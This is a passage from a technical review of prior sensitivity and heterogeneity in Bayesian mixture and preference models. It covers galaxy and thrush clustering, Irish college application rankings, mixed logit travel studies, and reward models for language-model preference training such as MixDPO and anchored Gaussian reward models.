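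For the second dataset, they grouped 1,000 mouse genes by how their activity changed after an influenza infection and looked at the probability that each pair of genes belongs together. Lowering α from 6 to 0.1 or raising it to 12 changed these probabilities by at most about 0.03, although the number of clusters expected before seeing the data ranged from 2 to 50. When they used the influence function to choose a change to the beta distribution, the effect was about ten times larger, but they still considered it too small to alter any scientific conclusion. Testing only different values of α would have missed most of this sensitivity, because changing α mainly alters the prior where the influence is small.

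Results were less stable for the third dataset, which contains genetic data from 155 Taita thrushes, an endangered Kenyan bird. The model allows each bird to have ancestry from several populations, and three populations dominated when α was 3. A few birds from the Mbololo forest had an unusually large share of the ancestry typical of the Ngangao forest, and a few Ngangao birds showed the reverse, which suggests migration between the forests. The worst-case prior nearly halved the unusual share in the Mbololo birds but had less effect on the Ngangao birds, so the evidence for migration from the Mbololo birds depends much more on the prior.

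The estimated number of thrush populations was even more sensitive to the prior. As α rose to 7, the expected number climbed almost to 20, the maximum the researchers had allowed, but most of these populations were nearly empty. Counting only populations with more than 20 genetic observations gave between two and four for values of α from 0.5 to 7. Ignoring tiny populations therefore removed most of the sensitivity, but it did not settle whether there are two populations or four.

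The straight-line approximation also failed in places. It predicted that three populations would remain above the threshold when α was 0.5, but refitting the model gave two. Under one worst-case prior, refitting sharply increased the estimate of one bird's ancestry from one population, and the approximation missed the change. The parameter for the first piece of that bird's stick rose and then fell as the prior changed, which a straight line can't reproduce. Every later piece comes from what the first one leaves over, so the error spread to the other populations. In an earlier workshop version, Giordano and colleagues found on the iris data that the approximation works better when it starts from a prior that gives many clusters and predicts the effect of moving to one that gives fewer.

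In the journal's published comments on the study, several statisticians asked whether other models or summaries would be more robust, and whether the method could handle other changes, such as removing individual data points. In one comment, Griffin and Kalli showed another case where the straight-line approximation fails and proposed analysing separate solutions of the fitting problem one at a time. Giordano and colleagues replied that derivatives are usually easy to compute, and that the hard part is showing that they predict the effect of a realistic change. They gave an example in which the method can never predict a difference of more than 1 between a posterior's mean and its median, although the true difference can be arbitrarily large. They also warned that a large worst-case effect doesn't prove that a conclusion is fragile, because the prior that causes it may be unreasonable. A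 sensible use of the method is therefore to find the priors that might matter and then refit the model with them.

### 384 priors for 82 galaxies

Refitting the model under each prior avoids the straight line. Statisticians have long tested mixture models on the speeds at which 82 galaxies are moving away from ours, and earlier Bayesian analyses had found from three to nine groups. In 2001 the statistician Murray Aitkin complained that the priors behind these answers were obscure but had a major effect on them. In response to Aitkin, Bettina Grün, Gertraud Malsiner-Walli and Sylvia Frühwirth-Schnatter wrote *How many data clusters are in the Galaxy data set?* They fitted a mixture of finite mixtures with normal components under all 384 combinations of five prior choices and recorded the most probable number of clusters each time.

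The estimated number of groups ranged from 2 to 20. For each choice, the table gives the settings with the lowest and highest average estimates across all the other choices. The figures come from *How many data clusters are in the Galaxy data set?*

| Prior choice | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet setting for the shares | 3.0 (setting 0.01) | 7.3 (setting 10) |
| Expected spread within a component | 3.5 (widest) | 6.9 (narrowest) |
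| Number of components, K | 4.0 (Poisson, mean 3.2) | 6.8 (1 to 30 equally likely) |
| Variance of the components' centres | 3.9 (630) | 6.7 (20) |
| Whether the Dirichlet setting shrinks as K grows | 4.7 (shrinks) | 5.9 (fixed) |

The prior on the number of components, K, had a smaller average effect on the estimated number of groups than the Dirichlet setting or the expected spread within a component. An analyst who expects narrow components will need more of them to cover the same data, whatever their prior on K.

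The prior choices also interact strongly, which these averages don't show. The estimates of up to 20 clusters occurred when the Dirichlet setting was fixed at a moderate or high value, the prior on K allowed many components, and the priors favoured narrow components with centres near the middle of the data. When the Dirichlet setting was 1/K instead of 1, no combination of the other choices gave more than seven clusters. Testing one prior choice at a time, with the others at their defaults, could therefore miss most of the range of estimates.

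### Do the sparse priors agree because of the data?

With a Dirichlet setting of 0.01/K, the disagreement almost disappeared. Nearly all of the 64 combinations of the other choices gave three clusters, and the rest gave two. A fixed setting of 0.01 also gave three in most cases, and occasionally two, four or five. Priors like these are called sparse because they put most of their probability on very few clusters. The posteriors were also concentrated on very few values, so a local check at this point would probably have shown little sensitivity to α.

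The data give strong evidence for more than one cluster, because they moved the estimate away from the number the prior made most probable. As K grows, a setting of 0.01/K approaches a Dirichlet process with an α of 0.01. For 82 galaxies, that process gives one cluster a prior probability of 95% and three clusters only 0.1%. To make three clusters more probable than one, the data had to favour three by nearly 900 to 1, and by even more when K is finite.

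The case against a fourth cluster, however, depends on the prior. Under the same Dirichlet process, the prior odds are 68 to 1 for three clusters over four, so the posterior will favour three unless the data favour four by more than that. The prior odds for four clusters over three are proportional to α, so they rise to about 1.5 to 1 with an α of 1 and about 15 to 1 with an α of 10. The sparse priors agree on three partly because they all make a fourth cluster so improbable, and their agreement is weak evidence of what an analyst with a different α should conclude.

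The researchers recommend treating the sparse answer as the minimum number of clusters needed to describe the data reasonably well. They tested the sparse prior on simulated data resembling the galaxies but with four known groups. When the groups were normally distributed and there were 1,000 observations, the prior recovered all four whatever the other settings. With 100 observations, it found too few if the analyst expected wide components. When the groups had flat distributions and there were 1,000 observations, it typically found six or seven, unless the priors allowed both wide components and widely spread centres. This minimum can therefore exceed the true number of groups if the components have the wrong shape.

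This dependence remains even when no prior is used. Aitkin's own analysis used maximum likelihood, which needs no prior, and found convincing evidence for three groups if they all have the same variance, or four if their variances can differ. In the simulations with flat groups, choosing the number of groups by maximum likelihood and the Bayesian information criterion never gave the correct number with 1,000 observations.

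With a different prior, the estimated number of clusters in the galaxy data can easily follow the analyst's expectations. Page, Ventrucci and Franco-Villoria (2023), in *Informed Bayesian Finite Mixture Models via Asymmetric Dirichlet Priors*, let the analyst specify an expected number of clusters, U. Their prior gives large weights to U of the mixture components and almost no weight to the others, so more than U clusters are very unlikely. They tried values of U from 2 to 10 on the galaxy data, and the most probable number of clusters in the posterior was always U, whether the prior probability of fewer than U clusters was 10% or 50%.

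The groups themselves changed much less. When U was 2 or 3, Page and colleagues found three clear clumps of galaxies. When U was 6 or more, a representative grouping always contained six clusters, even when the most probable number was ten. The additional clusters divided the two largest clumps in a fairly arbitrary way. The most probable number matched the number the analyst had put in, but checking which galaxies were grouped together would have shown that most of the extra clusters had no stable members.

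## Do different models find the same groups in the same preference data?

Irish college applications allow a similar test with real preferences, because statisticians have fitted several mixture models to the same set of rankings. The rankings come from the 53,757 people who applied to Irish degree courses in 2000. Each applicant listed up to ten of the 533 courses on offer, in order of preference.

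A central office matched these lists with exam results. Applicants earned up to 100 points in each of their six best subjects, and most courses took the applicants with the most points. The lowest total among those admitted is the course's points requirement, which many people in Ireland see as a measure of prestige. The Irish media regularly debate whether applicants follow their interests or choose courses for their high requirements, such as medicine and law. A mixture model might find a group whose lists mix prestigious courses from unrelated subjects if applicants want prestige, while groups should form around subjects if applicants follow their interests.

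The statistician Thomas Brendan Murphy co-wrote three analyses of these lists, each with different co-authors and a different model. He and Claire Gormley published the first in 2006. The second is *Preferences in college applications*, by Ali, Murphy and colleagues, and the third is *Bayesian Nonparametric Plackett-Luce Models for the Analysis of Preferences*, by Caron, Teh and Murphy (2014).

### Two formulas for a ranked list

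The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to lists. Every course has a positive weight w. An applicant fills the list from the top, choosing each course from those still left with a probability proportional to its weight:

P(a first, b second, …) = w_a / W × w_b / (W − w_a) × …

Here W is the sum of all the weights. If the only courses are computer science, engineering and arts, with weights of 4, 2 and 1, the probability of listing them in that order is 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%. With only two courses, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry, and each course's reward is the logarithm of its weight.

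The Mallows model instead starts from a central ranking. The probability of any ranking is proportional to e^(−θd), where d is its distance from the central ranking and θ measures how closely people agree. The distance can be the number of pairs of courses that the two rankings put in opposite orders. With three courses and θ = 1, 49% of people give the central ranking, 18% give each of the two rankings that swap one neighbouring pair, and 2% give the exact reverse. Ali and colleagues used a generalized version with a separate θ for each position, so a group can agree on its first choices but disagree about its eighth.

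The two formulas can divide the same people differently. Suppose the members of a group like five courses equally, so each course is the first choice of 20% of them. Plackett–Luce reproduces this exactly by giving the five courses equal weights. A Mallows group has a central ranking that must put the five courses in some order, and the best-fitting version predicts that 33% of people choose the first of them, 7% choose the fifth and 13% choose some other course. Several Mallows groups with different central rankings would fit better, so an analyst using Mallows could find several groups where one using Plackett–Luce finds a single group.

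### Twenty groups or two hundred?

Gormley and Murphy fitted Plackett–Luce mixtures by maximum likelihood and chose the number of groups with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). They also included a noise group for applicants who fitted no other group. The later analyses used Dirichlet-process mixtures. Meilă and Chen, who co-wrote the Mallows analysis with Murphy, reported further runs of that model in *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Generalized Mallows Models* (2010).

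| Analysis | Formula for each group | What sets the number | Groups in total | Larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gormley and Murphy | Plackett–Luce | BIC, no prior | About 20 | About 20 |
| Ali and colleagues | Generalized Mallows | Dirichlet process, α = 100 | 150 to 250 | 33 with at least nine people |
| Meilă and Chen | Generalized Mallows | Dirichlet process, α = 100 | 177 in one run | 23 to 27 with at least 1% of applicants |
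| Caron and colleagues | Plackett–Luce | Dirichlet process, prior on α proportional to 1/α | About 35 | 26 with more than ten people |

The totals differ by a factor of about ten, but the numbers of larger groups are much closer. Of the 177 clusters in Meilă and Chen's run, 114 contained a single applicant. In their model, a new cluster gives its first member's list the same probability as ten courses picked at random, and so does a noise group in which every course is equally likely. A Dirichlet process can therefore produce more than a hundred clusters from people whom a finite mixture would put in one noise group.

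The number of single-person clusters may also depend more on α than on the applicants. Both Mallows analyses set α to 100 because the researchers wanted fine-grained clusters. For this many people, that α implies about 630 clusters before seeing any data, about 100 of them with one member. Fitting the model to the applicants' lists removed most of the larger clusters, but the number with one member stayed close to what the prior implied. Caron and colleagues inferred α from the data and got values between 2 and 5, which correspond to 21 to 47 clusters.

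The analyses disagree more seriously about small groups. Ali and colleagues found a cluster of nine people who had each applied for two or three of the available courses in home economics teaching, and another of 119 people centred on an evening arts degree that suits people with jobs. Ali and colleagues say that the 2006 method could not have found the home economics group, and a rough calculation supports them. A new Plackett–Luce group needs a weight for each of the 533 courses, so with 53,757 applicants, adding one improves BIC only if the log-likelihood rises by about 2,900. Predicting a ten-course list perfectly instead of at random adds only about 63. A group therefore needs nearly 50 members to improve BIC, even if the model predicts their lists perfectly.

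Small groups would be easier to add to a model if each group needed fewer weights. *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data* (Santi, Friel and Vitelli, 2026) sorts items into blocks as well as people into clusters, and gives all the items in a block the same weight within each cluster. The method produced interpretable blocks from rankings of gene activity, and the same approach could reduce 533 course weights to a few dozen.

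A model that allows infinitely many components won't necessarily find small groups. Of the 26 clusters Caron and colleagues list, 25 have more than 1,200 members, and the other is a mixed collection of 47 people. None could be the evening arts group of 119. Their lower α is one possible reason, but their formula for each group and their fitting algorithm were also different, so we can't tell which was responsible.

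An analyst who plans to ignore tiny clusters can still benefit from letting the model form them and deleting them after fitting, rather than forbidding them beforehand. In the 20 largest clusters that Ali and colleagues found, θ was above 1 for nearly all of the first five positions, which means people chose the highest remaining course in the central ranking at least 63% of the time. When they fitted a Mallows mixture with exactly 20 groups, most θs were around 0.07, which lowers that figure to 7%. Outliers could explain the drop. If people in a group with a θ of 1 made 5% of their choices at random from all 533 courses, the best-fitting θ would fall to 0.07.

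### Subject, place and the largest group

All of these analyses found that applicants group by subject and by location. Gormley and Murphy, Meilă and Chen, and Caron and colleagues all separated applicants for computer science in Dublin from applicants for computer science elsewhere. Both formulas also produced a group that applied for many different subjects in the city of Cork, with 3,106 members in the Mallows analysis and 2,086 in the 2014 Plackett–Luce analysis. These conclusions held despite a change of formula, a change of prior and a tenfold change in the number of groups.

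The studies agreed less about particular groups. The largest group was computer science and engineering for Ali and colleagues, business in Dublin for Meilă and Chen, and social science and tourism for Caron and colleagues. The first two studies differed even though they used the same model with the same α. A university could safely conclude from these studies that location matters to applicants, but not which kind of applicant is most common.

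### Did applicants chase prestige?

Gormley and Murphy reported evidence of a race for high-profile courses. Ali and colleagues also found some evidence that prestige matters, because a few of their clusters mixed courses from different subjects that had high points requirements. Caron and colleagues looked for a cluster that combined medicine with law and found none. Their model put 1,701 applicants in a medicine cluster and 1,273 in a separate law cluster.

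The researchers' different standards of evidence help explain this difference. Caron and colleagues required one particular combination of subjects, while Ali and colleagues accepted any cluster that mixed high-points courses from different subjects. The choice of formula doesn't explain the difference, because the 2006 and 2014 papers both used Plackett–Luce, yet on prestige the 2006 paper is closer to the Mallows analysis.

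The papers also agree more than their statements about prestige suggest. Ali and colleagues concluded that other factors influence applicants more than prestige does. Caron and colleagues concluded that applicants choose mainly by subject and location, and cited the 2006 paper as agreeing with them. Prestige can influence some applicants without being the main motive for most.

The model may still explain part of the difference. The 2014 analysis found no clusters with between 48 and 1,224 members, so it could easily have put a few hundred people who listed both medicine and law into larger clusters. The lack of a prestige cluster is therefore good evidence against a large group of such applicants but weak evidence against a small one. Someone who only wants to know how many people listed both subjects can count them without a mixture model.

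Ali and colleagues also tested whether applicants put courses with the highest points requirements first. Across all applicants, requirements fell from the first choice to the last. But we should expect this even if nobody cares about prestige, because applicants who roughly know the requirements have a reason to list courses in descending order of points. If someone lists a course that requires 300 points above one that requires 400, listing the second is pointless, because anyone with enough points for the second also has enough for the first and will be offered the first instead.

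Within the clusters, the points requirements went up and down along the central rankings, which Ali and colleagues took as strong evidence against the prestige hypothesis. This evidence is also weaker than it looks, because a central ranking has only one course at each position. Its requirements can therefore jump around even if requirements fall steadily in most members' lists. If the jumps come at different positions in different clusters, they will largely cancel out when all the applicants are combined.

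Rankings alone can't show why people chose what they did. Two people may submit identical lists of medicine at five universities, one out of interest and the other for status. Telling them apart requires other data, such as their own explanations. Caron and colleagues cite a 2004 survey by O'Connell, Clancy and McCoy, in which new students said they chose their course mainly out of interest in the subject and their college mainly for its reputation and location. Prestige might therefore affect which college people choose within a subject, and a search for a cluster combining medicine and law would miss that effect.

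### Finite and infinite mixtures on other rankings

The Irish analyses differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one assumption. Mollica and Tardella made a more controlled comparison in *Bayesian Plackett-Luce mixture models for partially ranked data*. They fitted both finite mixtures and the Dirichlet-process mixture of Caron and colleagues to the same data, using a Plackett–Luce distribution for each group in both. They chose the number of groups in the finite mixtures with several criteria, including BIC and the deviance information criterion (DIC). DIC penalised extra groups less heavily than BIC here.

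The simulation used 100 datasets for each true number of groups, with 1,000 people ranking six items in each. The table shows the percentage of datasets in which each method found the correct number of groups when 70% of the rankings were incomplete.

| True number of groups | Finite mixture, DIC | Finite mixture, BIC | Dirichlet-process mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 97% | 95% | 90% |
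| 3 | 95% | 92% | 63% |
| 4 | 72% | 55% | 37% |

When only 16% of the rankings were incomplete, the success rates for four groups rose to 81%, 66% and 50%. With four groups and mostly incomplete rankings, BIC never found too many groups, while the Dirichlet-process mixture found too many in 38% of datasets and too few in 25%. The simulated data came from a finite mixture, which gave the finite mixtures an advantage.

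The Dirichlet process did better in a similar experiment with Mallows groups. In *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*, Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026) simulated 100 people in three groups, who each gave either a list of favourites or a set of pairwise choices. The Dirichlet-process mixture found three groups in 93% of datasets with lists and 87% of those with pairwise choices, compared with 57% and 33% for the finite mixture. But the researchers chose the finite mixture's number of groups by looking for a bend in a plot, and the plot had no clear bend for a quarter of the datasets. How an analyst chooses the number can therefore matter as much as whether the mixture is finite. When the Dirichlet-process mixture did find three groups, it grouped only about three people in a hundred differently from a three-group finite mixture.

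Zuccato and colleagues also analysed film ratings from 206 people. The plot for the finite mixture suggested two, six or eight groups, while the Dirichlet-process mixture gave two groups a posterior probability of about 98%. That probability is high partly because an α of 0.007 makes three groups about 50 times less likely than two under the prior. The two methods predicted which of two films a person preferred equally well, giving the correct answer an average probability of 68%. But the finite mixture in that comparison also had two groups, so the result doesn't show whether the number of groups affects prediction.

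In real data, Mollica and Tardella found that the choice of method could hide a difference between people or multiply the number of groups. In one dataset, 435 customers ranked six features of a car. The Dirichlet-process mixture and BIC both found one group, while DIC found two, with 71% of customers caring most about design and 29% about price. The researchers then compared rankings simulated from each fitted model with the real ones. The one-group model failed to reproduce how often customers ranked each feature first, and the two-group model passed narrowly. One Plackett–Luce group is therefore not enough to describe these customers, although a single group with a different formula might be.

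Mollica and Tardella's other dataset contains 15,449 ballots from the American Psychological Association's 1980 election, in which voters ranked up to five candidates. BIC selected 5 groups, DIC selected 10 and the Dirichlet-process mixture found 86. The ten-group model fitted the ballots as a whole but fitted poorly in comparisons between voters who had ranked different numbers of candidates. Mollica and Tardella therefore separately analysed voters who ranked one, two, three or all of the candidates, and found 13 groups in total.

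Separating the voters changed the apparent size of the bloc supporting the winner, candidate C. Groups whose most likely ranking put C first made up 30% of voters in the ten-group model and 56% in the separate analyses. But C's average share of support, which estimates how many voters ranked C first, was 25.9% in one analysis and 25.7% in the other. Any model that fits the ballots has to reproduce first choices fairly well, so the grouping hardly affects this average. It can, however, change whether most voters appear to belong to C's bloc.

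## Can inconsistent answers or a wrong assumed spread be mistaken for different values?

A mixture model may separate people with the same preferences into different groups because some answer more consistently than others. Suppose everybody prefers answer A to answer B by a reward gap of 1, and answer C to answer D by a gap of 2. Half the people answer carefully, with a β of 3, and the other half carelessly, with a β of 0.2. An analyst has many answers from each person and fits a two-group model that fixes β at 1. The fitted model has one group with gaps of 3 and 6 and another that appears nearly indifferent, with gaps of 0.2 and 0.4. It fits perfectly because choices depend only on β multiplied by the gap.

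Asking everyone again wouldn't reveal the mistake, because carelessness can be as persistent as a preference. The careful half pick A 95% of the time and the careless half 55%, so their persistent disagreement is 0.16. That is just above the 0.15 threshold at which the developer in an earlier example would personalise answers.

In both false groups, the second gap is twice the first, because β multiplies all of a person's gaps by the same positive number. A difference in β alone can't reverse a preference or change the ratio between two gaps, so if one group preferred B to A, or cared only about C and D, the analyst would have evidence of a difference in taste. This check assumes that each person is equally consistent on every question. Someone who answers cooking questions carefully but guesses on legal questions will seem to care about cooking and not about law.

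A wrong β can also change which answer has the higher average reward, as in the 60% example. With β fixed at 1, each careful person here counts 15 times as much towards that average as a careless one.

### When different values pass for carelessness

The opposite mistake is to treat an unusual taste as noise. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider companies that show ordinary users two answers from different chatbots and ask which is better. Nobody checks these users' work, so Cai and Li give each user an attentiveness η between 0 and 1. A user picks chatbot A's answer with probability

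1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer A. If a user picks A 60% of the time, μ could be 0.6 with full attention, or 1 with an attentiveness of 0.2. More answers can't separate these cases. Cai and Li separate them with outside information, such as a belief that μ rarely exceeds 0.7, or an estimate of μ from a few dozen comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts.

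Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that μ is the same for every user. An attentive user who likes the two chatbots equally often then looks the same as someone clicking at random, so the company would discard that user's answers. They suggest clustering the users or taking the users' prompts into account when this assumption fails, but clustering again requires assumptions about groups.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that everyone shares one reward function and that how consistently a person answers depends on characteristics such as age or gender. To separate the reward function from consistency, they require part of the formula for consistency to be known in advance.

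Their formula allows negative consistency, which they interpret as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. Suppose younger annotators prefer a casual answer to a formal one by 1, and older annotators prefer the formal one by 1. If the analyst fixes the younger group's consistency at 1, the casual answer is estimated to be better and the older group's consistency to be −1. If the analyst instead fixes the older group's consistency at 1, the formal answer is estimated to be better and the younger group's consistency to be −1. Both versions fit the data equally well. More varied questions could reveal the error if, for example, both age groups preferred accurate answers, because no single consistency value would then fit all of the older group's choices.

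### Taste and noise in travel choices

Economists have argued about this problem for more than two decades, mostly in studies of what people buy and how they travel. Their standard tool is the mixed logit model, in which each person's reward for an option is a weighted sum of its features, such as price and travel time. The weights vary between people according to a distribution that the analyst chooses. The predicted share of people who choose an option is the logistic probability averaged over that distribution. If the distribution has only a few possible values, the model is a mixture of groups, each with its own weights.

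Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain how differences in consistency appear in such a model. The more strongly factors outside the model affect someone's choices, the smaller all of that person's weights will look, so the weights are correlated across people. Tastes can also be correlated. People who respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances may also respond strongly to cheap loans, while people who dislike borrowing may want rebates and ignore loans. If the analyst estimates a correlation of 0.3 between the two weights, that number combines both patterns of taste with any differences in consistency, and the analyst can't tell from the choices how much each contributes.

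Danish travel data show how completely the split can depend on the model. Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, analysed 17,020 choices by 2,197 people between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. The table compares four of their models, all of which assume that the weights on time and cost are lognormal (their logarithms are normally distributed). A higher log-likelihood means a better fit. The last two columns, calculated from the published estimates, give what people would pay in Danish kroner to save an hour.

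| Model | Spread of log consistency | Log-likelihood | Median value of an hour | Mean value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent weights, no separate consistency | – | −9,462.84 | 21 | 170 |
| Correlated weights, no separate consistency | – | −9,326.70 | 26 | 87 |
| Independent weights, separate consistency | 1.86 | −9,326.45 | 26 | 84 |
| Correlated weights, separate consistency | 0.12 | −9,323.86 | 27 | 86 |

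In the third model, someone one standard deviation above the median is 6.4 times as consistent as the median person. In the fourth, that person is 1.1 times as consistent, and the spread in consistency is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet the two models fit almost equally well. Hess and Rose show that the last three models are the same model written in different ways, because multiplying two lognormal quantities gives another lognormal quantity. The small differences in fit come from simulation error.

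The estimated value of time hardly changes across those three models. It is the ratio of a person's weight on time to their weight on cost, and consistency scales both weights equally, so it cancels out. A transport planner estimating what people would pay for a faster road therefore doesn't need to settle whether the variation comes from taste or noise, as long as the model allows the weights to be correlated. If the model doesn't allow that correlation, the estimated mean value of an hour doubles.

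Attributing all the variation to consistency is a worse mistake. Hess and Rose first fitted a model in which everybody was identical, and it gave a value of 37.91 kroner per hour. Letting only consistency vary raised the log-likelihood by 1,121 but cut the value to 8.65 kroner. An analyst comparing these two models by fit alone would have chosen the second with great confidence, although the better models in the table give a median three times the second model's value.

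### The shape of the distribution

An analyst who correctly assumes that tastes vary must still choose the shape of their distribution, and some shapes imply that part of the population wants the opposite of what the rest want. When Hess and Rose assumed that the Danish travellers' weights were normally distributed and could be correlated, the weight on time had a mean of −0.106 and a standard deviation of 0.320. A normal distribution with these values puts 37% of people above zero, which would mean that they prefer a longer journey at the same price.

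A lognormal distribution keeps everyone's preference on the same side of zero, so it cannot imply that a minority has the opposite preference. It has the same number of parameters as the normal distribution but raised the log-likelihood by 327, so the data strongly favour it. A reward model that assumes normally distributed tastes could wrongly imply a similar minority, such as people who prefer inaccurate answers. If some people care about accuracy much more than others, the wide spread needed to describe them also extends below zero.

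Lognormal distributions cause a different problem. Willingness to pay is the value a person places on something divided by their sensitivity to price, and a lognormal distribution allows sensitivities very close to zero. Suppose everybody values flood protection equally, and price sensitivity has a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 on the logarithmic scale. The mean willingness to pay is then 7.4 times the median, and the least price-sensitive eighth of the population accounts for about four fifths of the total. These people's choices provide little information about how sensitive they are, since people with sensitivities of 0.1 and 0.01 both nearly ignore modest prices.

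*A new empirical approach for mitigating exploding implicit prices* (Crastes dit Sourd, 2023) measured how much this matters in surveys about coffee machines, flood protection, a Polish forest and chicken meat. One model used an ordinary lognormal distribution for price sensitivity. Another shifted that distribution away from zero, so that everybody had a minimum sensitivity. The benchmark modelled willingness to pay directly, using a distribution with a flexible shape.

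The ordinary lognormal gave mean values up to 14 times the benchmark (1,311% above it), with the largest gap for physical protection against floods. The shifted version's mean values were only 7.49% above the benchmark on average, although the differences varied considerably between surveys. The benchmark isn't a measurement of what people would actually pay, so the study doesn't prove that the lower values are correct. The two versions fitted the coffee data almost equally well, with BIC scores of 3,061 and 3,063 (lower is better). On the forest data, the ordinary lognormal was ahead by 28 BIC points, which analysts would normally count as strong evidence for it. Crastes dit Sourd still prefers the shifted version, partly because the ordinary lognormal's values are implausible.

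This is a judgement about tails, like the one about how strongly a minority might prefer answer B in the earlier 60% example. The median, and the share of people who would pay a given price, depend on that judgement much less than the mean does.

### Variation in strength of preference

Developers of language models have started to borrow from mixed logit. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, and normally uses one fixed β for every comparison. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) replaces that number with a lognormal or gamma distribution and learns the distribution's parameters during training. For each comparison, it averages the logistic probability over the possible values of β.

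They tested it on PRISM, Community Alignment and Anthropic HH, an older dataset about helpful and harmless answers. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers of Pythia-2.8B, a small model, to be better after preference training than before.

| Dataset | Fixed β | Lognormal β | Gamma β |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Community Alignment | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
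| Anthropic HH | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |

The choice between two reasonable shapes therefore changed the result on Anthropic HH by more than 13 percentage points, even though both distributions started with the same average β. The gamma distribution was the best choice on the first two datasets and the worst on the third. These results aren't very stable, however. An appendix to the paper reports different figures for the same comparison, with the same model and learning rate. There, the gamma distribution leads a fixed β by 5 points on PRISM instead of 11, and the lognormal trails the fixed β by 4 points on Anthropic HH instead of leading by 2.

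A higher win rate also isn't evidence that the learned distribution describes real people. In an appendix comparison on PRISM, a lognormal distribution that Imai and colleagues set by hand scored 63.5%, and the learned one scored 61.0%. In DPO, β also controls how far training moves the chatbot from its starting point, so changing it can improve the answers for reasons unrelated to differences between annotators.

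Imai and colleagues suggest using the learned variance of β to measure how much preferences differ in a dataset. The variance fell quickly on Anthropic HH, which came from about 115 annotators, and stayed higher on PRISM and Community Alignment, which had far more annotators and more controversial prompts. We would expect this ordering if the variance reflects real differences. But MixDPO draws β separately for each comparison and doesn't record who answered, so it is equivalent to one shared reward with a different S-shaped curve. For example, if half the draws of β were 3 and half were 0.2, the probability of choosing the higher-reward response would be 75% at a reward gap of 1 and only 80% at a gap of 2. The method can't show whether β varies between people, between questions or from one moment to the next.

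MixDPO can't represent people who prefer the other answer either, because β is always positive. If 80% of annotators prefer A by 3 and 20% prefer B by 3, A wins 77% of comparisons, and the model will fit this as a moderate preference for A. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly people respond to a shared notion of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

### Giving each answer its own spread

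Instead of one distribution of β for a whole dataset, a Gaussian reward model gives each answer a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve. A large s is supposed to mark answers that divide people. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons don't identify these quantities. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 0.5 give answer 1 a 92% chance of winning, and so do means of 4 and 2 with standard deviations of 1.

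Multiplying the numbers for every answer by the same amount would only change the units. But annotators compare each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so an analyst could double the numbers for one prompt and halve them for another without changing any predicted choice. Unless the model's form links the prompts, we can't tell from the estimated standard deviations which prompts divide people most.

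Fang and colleagues add two fixed thresholds, which they call anchors, and the training data record whether each answer's reward exceeds each one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If an answer passes the lower threshold 84% of the time and the higher one 16% of the time, its mean reward must be 0 and the standard deviation 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. Fang and colleagues prove that, in general, the two probabilities determine both the mean and the standard deviation.

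The proof requires the threshold labels to come from the same distribution of rewards as people's choices. Existing preference datasets usually lack such labels, so in the experiments an existing reward model or a DeepSeek language model scored each answer, and the researchers turned each score into two yes-or-no labels. A single model's score doesn't directly show how much people disagree about an answer, so the resulting s may partly measure how hard that score is to predict.

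The anchors improved accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. After training on MultiPref, a dataset in which annotators often disagreed, the Gaussian model chose the better answer 73.2% of the time without anchors and 80.4% with labels from a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below an ordinary Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%. After training on another dataset, HelpSteer3, it beat the Bradley–Terry model on both benchmarks. None of the comparison models had access to the judge's labels, so the improvement could come from the information in those labels about which answers are good, without the model having learned anything more about disagreement. Using labels from several people per answer would test this and would also fit the theorem better.

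### How wrong can the model of human behaviour be?

Every method above relies on a formula for how people turn rewards into choices, and no such formula is exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how far a small error in that formula can distort the inferred rewards. They study tasks, such as steering a vehicle, in which an observer infers a person's goal from their actions. They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the assumed and true probabilities of every action match and grows as they differ more.

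Hong and colleagues prove a discouraging worst-case result. If actions can take any value in a continuous range, then for any dataset and any assumed formula, people's true behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the formula and still make the inferred reward badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof makes the exact actions in the dataset much more likely under one particular reward, while changing almost nothing else. This resembles the notches in the earlier argument about brittle priors, and Hong and colleagues likewise consider such behaviour unlikely in practice.

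They also prove a reassuring result for behaviour that is strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, this means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, always curves downwards by at least some amount c. An action that becomes less attractive as the parameter rises can't become attractive again later. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most

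(2 / c) × the average KL divergence.

The condition can fail in simple cases. In one example, moving up on a small grid is the best action when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

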